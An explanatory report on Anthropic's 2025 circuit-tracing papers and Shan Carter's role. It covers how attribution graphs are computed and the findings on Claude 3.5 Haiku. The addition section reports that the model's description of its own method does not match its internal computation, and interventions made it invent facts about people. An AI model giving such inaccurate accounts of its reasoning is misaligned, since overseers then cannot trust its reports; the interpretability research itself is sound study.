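# Shan Carter and Anthropic's circuit tracing and attribution-graph papers

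## Who is Shan Carter, and what was Carter's part in the two papers?

Shan Carter is a researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, and has long worked on ways of visualizing neural networks. Carter's field is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain in human terms the steps by which a trained network turns an input into an output. Training produces those steps through a very large number of small numerical adjustments, not through hand-written code, so no one fully understands how the finished model works.

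On 27 March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published two long companion papers on this problem. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described a method for drawing a diagram, called an attribution graph, of the intermediate steps behind a model's next word on a particular prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

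Carter is the ninth of 27 authors on both papers. The methods paper marks eight authors as core contributors, and the second paper also marks a lead contributor. Carter has no such mark on either. Each paper closes with a statement of author contributions, which divides the work under headings such as "Infrastructure and Tooling", "Interactive Graph Interface" and "Paper writing, infrastructure, and review". This report has not established which of these jobs Carter did. Carter's career makes the interface a plausible guess, but it is safest to credit the papers' results and opinions to the team.

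Most outsiders who have made such graphs used a tool from a separate project. Anthropic (2025) released it on 29 May as an open-source library, along with a website, Neuronpedia, where anyone can explore graphs of openly available models. Participants in the company's Fellows program led the project, in collaboration with the group Decode Research.

### Earlier work

Carter was a founding editor of Distill, an online machine learning journal that began in 2017. Many of the diagrams in its articles were interactive, so readers could drag a slider or hover over part of a network and see what changed.

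Carter's fullest statement on why this might matter is a Distill essay from the same year, written with the physicist Michael Nielsen, on using artificial intelligence to augment human intelligence. Carter and Nielsen contrasted handing a computer a problem and getting an answer back with a use they thought neglected, in which the computer gives people new concepts and operations that they absorb and then think with. One of their examples was a tool for designing typefaces, in which a generative model represents each font as a point in a space of many dimensions. Subtracting the average position of the ordinary fonts from that of the bold ones gives a direction that roughly corresponds to boldness, and a designer can push any font along it. The essay was about creative tools and had little to do with auditing models, but the 2025 papers also start from the idea that a direction inside a network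 can match a concept people already have a name for.

Carter co-wrote the opening article of the Circuits thread, a series that Distill ran from March 2020 to April 2021. The series proposed studying image-recognition networks through individual neurons and the connections between them. In 2021 Carter was the fourth author of "Multimodal Neurons", which examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that links pictures with text. One neuron in CLIP responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man, so it seemed to track an idea more than a particular appearance.

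Anthropic's series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, extends this programme to language models, and Anthropic acknowledges the strong influence of the Distill articles on the series' home page. One paper in the series, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), lists Carter 22nd of 24 authors, again without the core contributor's mark. The team extracted a large number of interpretable units from a very small language model and put them online for readers to browse. In April 2024, Carter, Chris Olah and three colleagues signed a recruiting note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that described mechanistic interpretability as a small, fast-growing field. Carter also explained the team's work on features to WIRED that year.

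The 2025 papers treat the interface as an essential part of the research. Lindsey and colleagues report that the raw data of an attribution graph is "not particularly useful on its own", and they count their interactive display among their most important advances over earlier work, which had computed attributions in a similar way. Ameisen and colleagues argue that a researcher cannot hold thousands of interacting parts in mind at once, so the parts have to make sense one at a time, and the display has to let the researcher move among them without losing track. This view clearly resembles the one in the 2017 essay, but the resemblance does not show that Carter brought the idea to the team. Olah, who also edited Distill, is an author of both papers, and the view may by then have been widely shared.

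Both papers came out in the style of Distill, as web pages with interactive diagrams rather than PDFs. Willison welcomed this format in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post on a personal blog.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or special characters, and produces new tokens one at a time. Text can be divided into tokens in unexpected ways. For example, one model in Ameisen and colleagues' paper has a special "Caps Lock" token, so it writes the acronym DAG as that token followed by "dag".

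The model begins by converting each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and there is one such stream for every token position in the text. Two kinds of component add to it. Attention layers move information from one position to another, so that the stream at the end of a sentence can pick up something about its subject. MLP layers (the letters stand for "multi-layer perceptron") process the information at each position separately. Leaving aside some rescaling, a typical layer takes the vector x at one position and does this:

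u = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x′ = u + MLP(u)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities and uses those to pick the next token.

The plus signs mean that each component adds its output to a shared total without erasing anything outright, so something written by the second layer may still be available to the fifteenth. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of a late component's input came directly from an early one. Attention complicates the question because an attention layer determines both which earlier positions to draw on and what to carry over from them. The method in the 2025 papers traces what attention carries over and takes the choice of positions as given.

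An MLP layer consists of neurons. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with a fixed list of weights by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. If the match is weak or negative, the neuron stays mostly inactive, but if it is strong, the neuron activates and adds a fixed output vector to the stream, in proportion to its activity.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers can name some neurons, such as the spider neuron in CLIP, by looking at the inputs that excite them. Most neurons in language models are harder to name because they are active on a mix of unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

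The Distill thread had already described the problem in an image classifier. One neuron detects cars, and the connections feeding it are easy to follow. Window detectors excite it in the upper part of the picture and wheel detectors in the lower part. In the next layer, the network spreads the information about cars across several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, instead of forming a better car detector.

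The leading explanation is superposition. A network can use more concepts than it has neurons, so it cannot dedicate a neuron to each one. It can instead represent each concept as a direction, which is a particular mixture of activity across many neurons. There can be far more directions than neurons if the directions overlap a little.

A toy case with two neurons and three concepts shows how this can work. Plot the activity of the first neuron on one axis and that of the second on the other, and let the three concepts be arrows of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart:

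- concept A = (1, 0)
- concept B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- concept C = (−0.5, −0.87)

We can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the current activity by that concept's arrow, entry by entry, and adding the results. When A alone is present, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, so setting negative readings to zero gives exactly the right answer. When A and B are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts still show up, but at half their proper strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. This arrangement represents three concepts with only two neurons, and it works well as long as few concepts occur together. That is usually true in text, because a given sentence is unrelated to most of the concepts a model represents. But all three concepts affect the first neuron, so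 anyone who inspects it alone will struggle to say what it is for.

Superposition also affects a network's connections. Ameisen and colleagues describe a unit that apparently serves to make the model write "15" but also raises the scores of unrelated words such as "gag" and "duty". They regard these extra links as interference. The links do little harm to the model's output, since "duty" is hardly ever a plausible next word when the model is about to write a number. But they make the network harder to interpret, because a list of a unit's strongest connections mixes useful ones with accidental ones.

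### Features

If concepts are directions and not neurons, the task is to find the directions. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they trained on the activity of the first. It learns to rebuild each pattern of activity as a weighted sum of fixed directions,

activity ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

under a penalty that keeps nearly all of the weights a₁, a₂, a₃ at zero on any given input. There are usually many more directions available than neurons. Without the penalty the second network could use any mixture that happened to fit. With it, the network has to explain each input by a handful of directions, and a good many of these turn out to correspond to something a person can recognize. The directions, together with the weights that measure their activity, are features.

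The 2025 papers use features from cross-layer transcoders, which are related to autoencoders but imitate the output of the MLP layers instead of redescribing existing activity. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 on average are active on each token.

Many features in the early layers respond to a specific word or phrase. In later layers, some respond to a subject, such as the danger of mixing common cleaning chemicals. Others are easier to describe by their effect on the output. One causes the model to output a number nine greater than another number in the text, and another promotes the names of US state capitals. Some features, like neurons, still respond to a mix of things with no apparent connection. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of one that is active on the word "rhythm", Michael Jordan and several other things.

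A feature's label is a human judgement, which a researcher makes by reading passages where the feature is active, strongly or weakly. The label can be wrong even when the subject is simple. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, judging by the text that followed it. When they charted its activity over all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found that it responded more narrowly, to one number ending in 6 together with another ending in 9. Researchers can't check a feature that seems to stand for "harmful request" as completely, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that labels in such areas hide many distinctions. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to the cells of a body, but note that biologists know what a cell is, while the notion of a feature is still fuzzy and changes as the tools improve.

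### Circuits

A list of features shows what a model represents, but explaining how the model gets from one representation to the next also requires the connections between features. A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce some behaviour. In the image classifier, the window, wheel and car detectors and their connections form a small circuit.

Researchers have come to use the word "circuit" more loosely. In the Distill thread, the connections in a circuit were the network's own weights, which stay the same for every input. Later studies often applied the term to any group of components that matters for a task, including whole attention layers, and estimated the strength of a connection by disabling part of the network and seeing what changed. That can locate the parts a behaviour depends on without making clear what any of them does.

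Ameisen and colleagues would ideally describe a circuit whose units and connections a person can interpret, with connections that hold for every input. They acknowledge that their own work falls short of this. The units in an attribution graph are features, and each connection has a definite numerical value, but these values are valid only for the prompt on which the researchers computed them. They need a new graph for a different sentence, even one about the same subject.

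## How is an attribution graph computed and explored on screen?

Ameisen and colleagues explain their method mainly by showing how a model completes an acronym. They gave an 18-layer research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model probably had not memorized its initials and had to assemble them from the words in the prompt. The three letters form a single token, so one graph can cover the whole answer.

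### Training the transcoder

The team must train a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, for a model before it can draw any graphs. This step takes the most compute, but the same CLT then works for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, would take roughly 210 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. For the 9B version and 5 million features, they estimate about 3,800 hours.

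The CLT imitates the model's MLP layers, and each of its features belongs to one layer and reads the residual stream there. At a given token position, the activities of the features in layer ℓ are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

where x(ℓ) is the residual stream vector. Each row of the matrix W_enc(ℓ) is the encoder vector of one feature, which the feature compares with x(ℓ) just as a neuron does with its weights. JumpReLU then sets the result to zero if it is below a threshold and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

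The difference from a neuron is in the output. A neuron adds to the stream only at its own layer, while a CLT feature has a separate output vector, called a decoder vector, for its own layer and for each later one. The CLT's estimate of what the MLP in layer 5 produces is therefore a sum over five layers of features:

ŷ(5) = W_dec(1→5) a(1) + W_dec(2→5) a(2) + … + W_dec(5→5) a(5)

Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to make the total of two quantities as small as possible:

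- reconstruction error = the sum over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², where y(ℓ) is the MLP's real output
- sparsity penalty = λ × the sum over features of tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ), where dᵢ is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end

The function tanh starts at zero and levels off at one, so for strongly active features the penalty is close to a simple count. The constant λ sets the balance between the two quantities, because a CLT that uses more features at once can imitate the model better but is harder to read. The team chose λ partly by testing which levels of sparsity gave readable results in its graph interface. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token.

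A transcoder replaces the MLP, which makes it possible to calculate the direct effect of one feature on another. The sparse autoencoders used in earlier work would be less suitable, because they would leave the MLP's complicated behaviour between one set of features and the next.

Features can write to many layers because models repeat information across layers. In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying a piece of information to keep it legible. A transcoder with separate features for each layer represents every round of amplification as a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", such a per-layer transcoder gave a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, while the CLT reduced them all to features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to follow but hides any repetition that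 does occur in the model.

*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, an August 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organizations, compared the two designs on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. CLTs generally did better even with the same number of parameters, though per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. Per-layer transcoders take less compute to train, and many of the graphs that outsiders make use them.

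### Fitting the replacement to one prompt

The researchers build a replacement model by replacing the real MLP outputs with the CLT's estimates. Errors in one layer feed into the next, and the replacement model's most likely next token matches the original model's only about half the time. To explain how the original model processed the acronym, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid only for that prompt.

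The researchers run the original model on the prompt and record how much the CLT's estimate differs from the model's actual output at every layer and position. They add these differences back in as constants, called error terms. They also record the attention patterns and normalization denominators from the original run and hold them fixed. Attention patterns are the proportions in which each position draws on the earlier ones. Normalization denominators are the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream before a component reads it.

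Fixing the attention percentages and normalization factors makes the direct effects between features linear. Doubling a feature's activity doubles its contribution to a later feature's input, and the contributions of several features add up. Suppose the last position in the prompt takes 30% of its input through some attention head from the word "Digital". If the 30% is constant, the last position receives 0.3 times a fixed transformation of the vector at "Digital". In ordinary attention, the percentage also depends on that vector, so the last position receives a product of two things that both vary with it, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them. Normalization causes similar trouble, since dividing by the size of the whole vector makes the effect of each part depend on all the others. With both held constant and the MLPs replaced, the only nonlinear step left is the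 threshold at each feature.

Because attention is frozen, the graph does not explain the attention patterns. In the acronym graph, for example, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by shaping those patterns.

On this one prompt, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original by construction. The match is no evidence that the CLT is good, because the error terms would supply everything if the CLT were useless. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

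### Nodes and edges

The graph is a picture of the local replacement model at work. It has four kinds of node:

- Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt as they enter the model.
- Feature nodes stand for features that are active at a particular position. A feature that is active on two tokens has two nodes.
- Error nodes stand for the error terms. They can influence other nodes but have no incoming edges, because nothing in the CLT accounts for them.
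- Output nodes stand for likely next tokens, such as "DAG".

An edge runs from a source node s to a target node t, and its value is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activity and w(s→t) is the fixed linear weight between the two. To find the weight, the software takes the source's decoder vectors, follows them along every route to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and measures how well the result matches the target's encoder vector. Routes that pass through another feature do not count towards the edge. They appear in the graph as paths of two or more steps. For embedding and error nodes, which have no activity level, the software uses the node's vector directly.

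An example with invented numbers shows how the edges add up. The target is a feature that promotes tokens beginning with "DA", and its threshold is 1.5.

| Source | Activity | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "Digital" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| An "Analytics" feature | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| A feature for some other word | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| An error node | n/a | n/a | 0.3 |
| **Total input** | | | **3.3** |

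The total is above the threshold, so the target's activity is 3.3. The edges divide this activity exactly among the sources, with 2.0 coming from "Digital". But removing the "Digital" feature would lower the total to 1.3, which is below the threshold, so the target would lose all 3.3 of its activity. An edge accurately measures a source's contribution in one run of the model, but it may poorly predict what happens when someone changes the run.

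The software computes the edges one target at a time, working backwards from each target to everything that feeds it. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features. For long prompts, the team can start from the output and expand only the most influential nodes, instead of computing a full graph and discarding most of it.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to remove the unimportant ones. The pruning algorithm ignores the signs of the edges and rescales each node's incoming edges to add up to one. In the invented example, "Digital" would supply 2.0 out of 4.9, or about 41%, of the target's input. If the target in turn supplied half of the input to "DAG", then "Digital" would have an influence of about 0.2 on the answer by that path. The algorithm adds up all such paths, however long. If A is the table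 of rescaled edges, the total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

with I the identity matrix. When there are several output nodes, the algorithm weights them by their probabilities.

It then ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. A similar step keeps the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. These thresholds typically cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand and that the choice is arbitrary.

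They show the effect of the node threshold on a second fictional acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from non-error nodes still in the graph.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
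| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 0.95 to 0.8 removes more than three quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. This looks like a good trade for someone who has to read the result, but it means a default graph already leaves out a good deal before the reader simplifies it further. Other prompts give larger graphs, and a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

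### Reading the graph on screen

In the interface, the prompt runs along the bottom and the layers of the model rise above it, with the output at the top. Each node stands above its token at the height of its layer. (For the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues set the height by the longest path from the input instead, and merged the error nodes at each position into one.)

Hovering over a node shows information about it, and clicking selects it and shows its connections. A researcher could start at the "DAG" output, look at the features with the strongest edges into it, click one, and continue down towards the prompt. The interface lets the researcher return to earlier nodes and paths, which is useful because most nodes have many inputs and which one matters is often unclear at first.

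To help researchers label a feature, the display highlights the tokens that activate it in passages of text and lists the tokens it most promotes and most suppresses. The passages are usually enough to label features in the early layers, while the promoted tokens are often more helpful in the late layers. Features in the middle layers are harder to label, and researchers may also need to look at their connections. The team sometimes started with labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable.

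Researchers can pin a node to a separate panel by holding Ctrl or Cmd while clicking it, and they use this panel to collect the part of the graph that seems to matter. Finally, they merge related nodes into supernodes. In the acronym graph, for example, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. The team treats them as one because only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes.

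Grouping nodes into supernodes is a matter of judgement. The team generally wants the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction, but no automatic clustering method it tried could produce all the groupings it needed. Some groupings are quite loose. In a graph about Michael Jordan, one supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the results.

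After these steps, the acronym graph is small enough to describe in words. Its three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right place in the acronym. These feed into features that promote "DAG", in some cases through a "say DA_" group. Other features represent that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there. Each word also connects directly to the output through attention alone.

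The team then tested this account on the original model by reversing the activity of each supernode in turn, with the attention patterns still fixed. Suppressing a word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". An edge already measures the direct effect of one feature on another, so a test with fixed attention is almost bound to confirm that effect. Ameisen and colleagues say the real test is whether the predicted effects appear further along. Some of those effects were weak. Reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" made little difference to the answer, and "say _A" had a clear effect only when the team set it to −5 times its normal activity. This may be partly because the "say _A" supernode contains only one feature, while "say D_" contains six.

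Lindsey and colleagues value the interface highly because, they write, "Interpretability is ultimately a human project", and a method is useful only so far as people can understand and trust its results. They argue that future research should consider how an explanation will work on a page or screen as well as its theoretical basis. They report that a practiced user can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though interventions take more time. These estimates are the team's impressions of its own work and apply to prompts where the method succeeds.

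### The public tools

The team published the code for a simplified version of its interface along with the papers, but this was of limited use to outsiders until the open-source release of May 2025 let them make new graphs. The released library, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), computes graphs, displays them in the same interface as the papers, and lets users adjust the activity of features to see how the output changes. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Because the library needs a model's weights, outsiders cannot make new graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, though they can browse the published ones on Neuronpedia.

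On Neuronpedia, a user types a prompt and gets a graph a few seconds later, which they can annotate and share as a link. Johnny Lin, who created the site, reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) that users had made almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June. By August they had made more than 7,000. That month Lin announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) that users could also run interventions from the graph. In the demonstration, Gemma 2 2B completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and suppressing the "Texas" supernode changes its answer from Austin to Albany. Graphs for a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, were limited at the time to 64 tokens, or a few sentences.

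In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the library could now handle any model in the widely used Transformers format, once someone writes a short mapping for it. Such a model still needs transcoders. Ready-made per-layer transcoders exist for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but the library's documentation lists cross-layer transcoders for only three models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a separate library meant to make cross-layer transcoders easier to train.

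*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) describes a new kind of graph that deals with the attention problem directly. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, replaced attention layers as well as MLPs with sparse features. The resulting graphs have extra nodes for attention, and selecting one shows which features caused it to draw on a particular position. Neuronpedia offered these graphs for a single small model, Qwen3 1.7B.

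Other researchers have tried to reduce the manual work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to cluster features into labelled supernodes that Neuronpedia can display. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a pipeline in which language models do the grouping. On two-step questions about capitals, the pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts, though the researchers knew in advance what that step should be. By automated measures, its supernodes were as interpretable as human ones. The researchers also had the pipeline annotate 200 graphs of Wikipedia text and used a language model to pick out those worth a person's attention.

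Researchers were still using the library in October 2026, when *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applied it to nine open per-layer transcoders. In the late layers of the graphs, "neuron features", which the paper's subtitle calls neurons in disguise, made up at least 40% of the features for eight of the transcoders and about 38% for the ninth. The share was lower in the early layers. If this holds more widely, the features in open graphs differ less from the model's own neurons than you might expect from their name. The circuit tracer is still featured on Neuronpedia's home page, alongside newer Anthropic methods such as natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into text.

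## What did the graphs show about Claude 3.5 Haiku?

Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024, and much more capable models have appeared since. Lindsey and colleagues offer their cases as "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt but not necessarily on others. They tested each graph by intervening on the original model, usually by setting a group of features to a negative multiple of their normal activity, a stronger intervention than switching them off. They give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

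### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" with 98% probability. A person would probably find the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals in general. Together, the "Texas" features and the capital features raise the score of "Austin", partly through "say Austin" features. The graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that bypasses the "Texas" features.

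Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model switched to other state capitals, mainly Albany and Sacramento. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals. The team then tried replacing the middle step, "Texas". It found "California" features using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When it suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The same procedure worked for other places, though those outside the United States needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into this circuit.

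| Features replacing "Texas" | Multiplier on their activity | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria (92%) |
| China | 8 | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople (93%) |

If the shortcut alone determined the answer, changing the middle step would not change the answer. The swaps are therefore good evidence that the model uses the step, but they don't measure how much the shortcut contributes when the model runs normally.

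This finding has held up well in other models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced 50 questions about state capitals in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, and found groups of neurons for "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". *ADAG* (2026) automatically described the same Llama circuit. The pipeline in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* missed the intermediate step in only three of its two-step questions, and human reviewers could see the step in two of those three graphs.

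*MicroLens* (2026) studied the same question in Google's Gemma 3 4B by reading likely words out of the residual stream. At the last token of the Dallas prompt, "Texas" became readable at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26, the order expected if the model works in two steps. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at the word "Dallas" again changed the answer to "Sacramento".

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found this orderly progression through the layers on two-step questions, but the order broke down as the number of steps grew. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their written reasoning turned off. The models could recall every fact separately, but they combined two remembered facts correctly only 37–64% of the time, and chains of four or more at most 12% of the time. So a model can chain two facts internally, as Haiku does with Dallas, but even much newer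 models often fail to.

### Rhymes

In the second case, the team asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because the model writes one token at a time, the researchers expected it to improvise, writing most of the line freely and only then choosing a last word that rhymed and made sense.

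In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the rhyming sound activated them, and they later promoted "rabbit" as the last word. They seem to be the model's ordinary features for the two words rather than special planning features.

The team tested this by intervening at the line break. With the second line already written as far as "starving", suppressing "rabbit" raised the probability of "habit" from 19% to 95%. The team could also make the line end in "green" by suppressing both candidates and activating a "green" feature from another poem. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect.

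The candidate end words also affect the words leading up to them. When the team stopped the model after "His hunger was" and suppressed "rabbit", the model finished the line with "a powerful habit". This is evidence that the model writes towards a chosen ending, since "like a starving habit" would not have made sense.

The team then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. The paper lists one line ending in "hare" as a success, so it is unclear how strictly the team counted. The team found planned words in only about half of the poems it studied. Either the transcoder lacks features for some words or the model doesn't always plan.

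Several studies have since looked for planning in open models, with mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which a model represents the target rhyme at the end of the first line, from backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words that lead up to the rhyme. It reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and circuits that resemble Haiku's.

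*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that read information out of a model's activity. In Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the probes identified the rhyme much better at the line break and the word before it than at later positions in the second line. This pattern appeared as the models got larger. A probe can detect information that the model may not be using.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), by Hanna and Ameisen, tested whether Qwen3 models plan rhymes in advance. Suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activating those for another sound made the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters switch to the new rhyme. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, but this didn't seem to help, since a steered model was just as likely to reach the new rhyme when given the original words. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models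 plan forward but not backward.

The least favourable result comes from *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tried the injection test on open models with open cross-layer transcoders. The injected word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them, but the rhyme never changed. The intervention affected only the next token. This could mean that the models don't plan. However, the test can only detect a plan through features that write a rhyme word, and the open transcoders may not have the right ones.

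Larger models probably have information about the rhyme available at the line break, and some of them probably use it. There is much less evidence outside Claude 3.5 Haiku that a model composes the whole line towards a particular word.

### Adding 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", the model answers 95, and the graph shows it working along separate paths. One path deals with rough size, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feeding a feature for sums near 92. Another deals only with the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a "lookup" feature for that pair of endings, which promotes sums ending in 5. Together, these paths point to 95 because it is near 92 and ends in 5.

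Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs the lookup features. Let f(a, b) be the amount by which a feature's total input exceeds its threshold when the two numbers are a and b. Each number makes its own separate contribution to the total, so

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because the same four contributions appear on both sides. Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right is positive too, and the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. A feature that takes its input directly from the two numbers therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" in general. The model needs an intermediate step that recognizes particular pairs.

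Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92, and Ameisen and colleagues advise treating such arithmetic with caution. There is better evidence that the paths are separate, because suppressing the rough-size inputs also left the last-digit path alone. These findings broadly agree with earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons and described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics".

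When the team asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for the sum asked in conversation had the same addition features as the graph for the bare sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition by different processes, and that it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data. If so, the model's account of its method is plausible text about addition that gives little information about what the model did.

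The lookup feature was also active in text with no visible sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, which again means adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Replacing this lookup feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the most likely year to 1998.

### Unknown names

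Language models sometimes make up facts about people they have no information on, but Claude 3.5 Haiku often declines to answer instead. It answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a fictitious person, it apologizes and replies that it found no record of him.

The graphs suggest that the model declines to answer by default. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, and "unknown name" features add to the effect. A familiar name overrides the default. On the Jordan question, features for Michael Jordan and a group of "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers "basketball".

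Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question reduced the probability of a refusal from 99.7% to about 9%, and chess became the most likely answer. Suppressing them on the Jordan question produced odd replies such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified". But activating "unknown name" on the Jordan question didn't produce a refusal, and the successful interventions needed activity far above normal. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. They note that Ferrando and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities that affected a model's behaviour in similar ways.

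This circuit may explain some false answers. When the team asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognized his name but could not supply a correct title. When the team suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The team also tried the reverse with Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors, about whom the model normally declines to answer questions. When they turned "known answer" up 15-fold, the model credited Batson with a nonexistent book called "The Batson Principle".

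### Reasoning backwards from a hint

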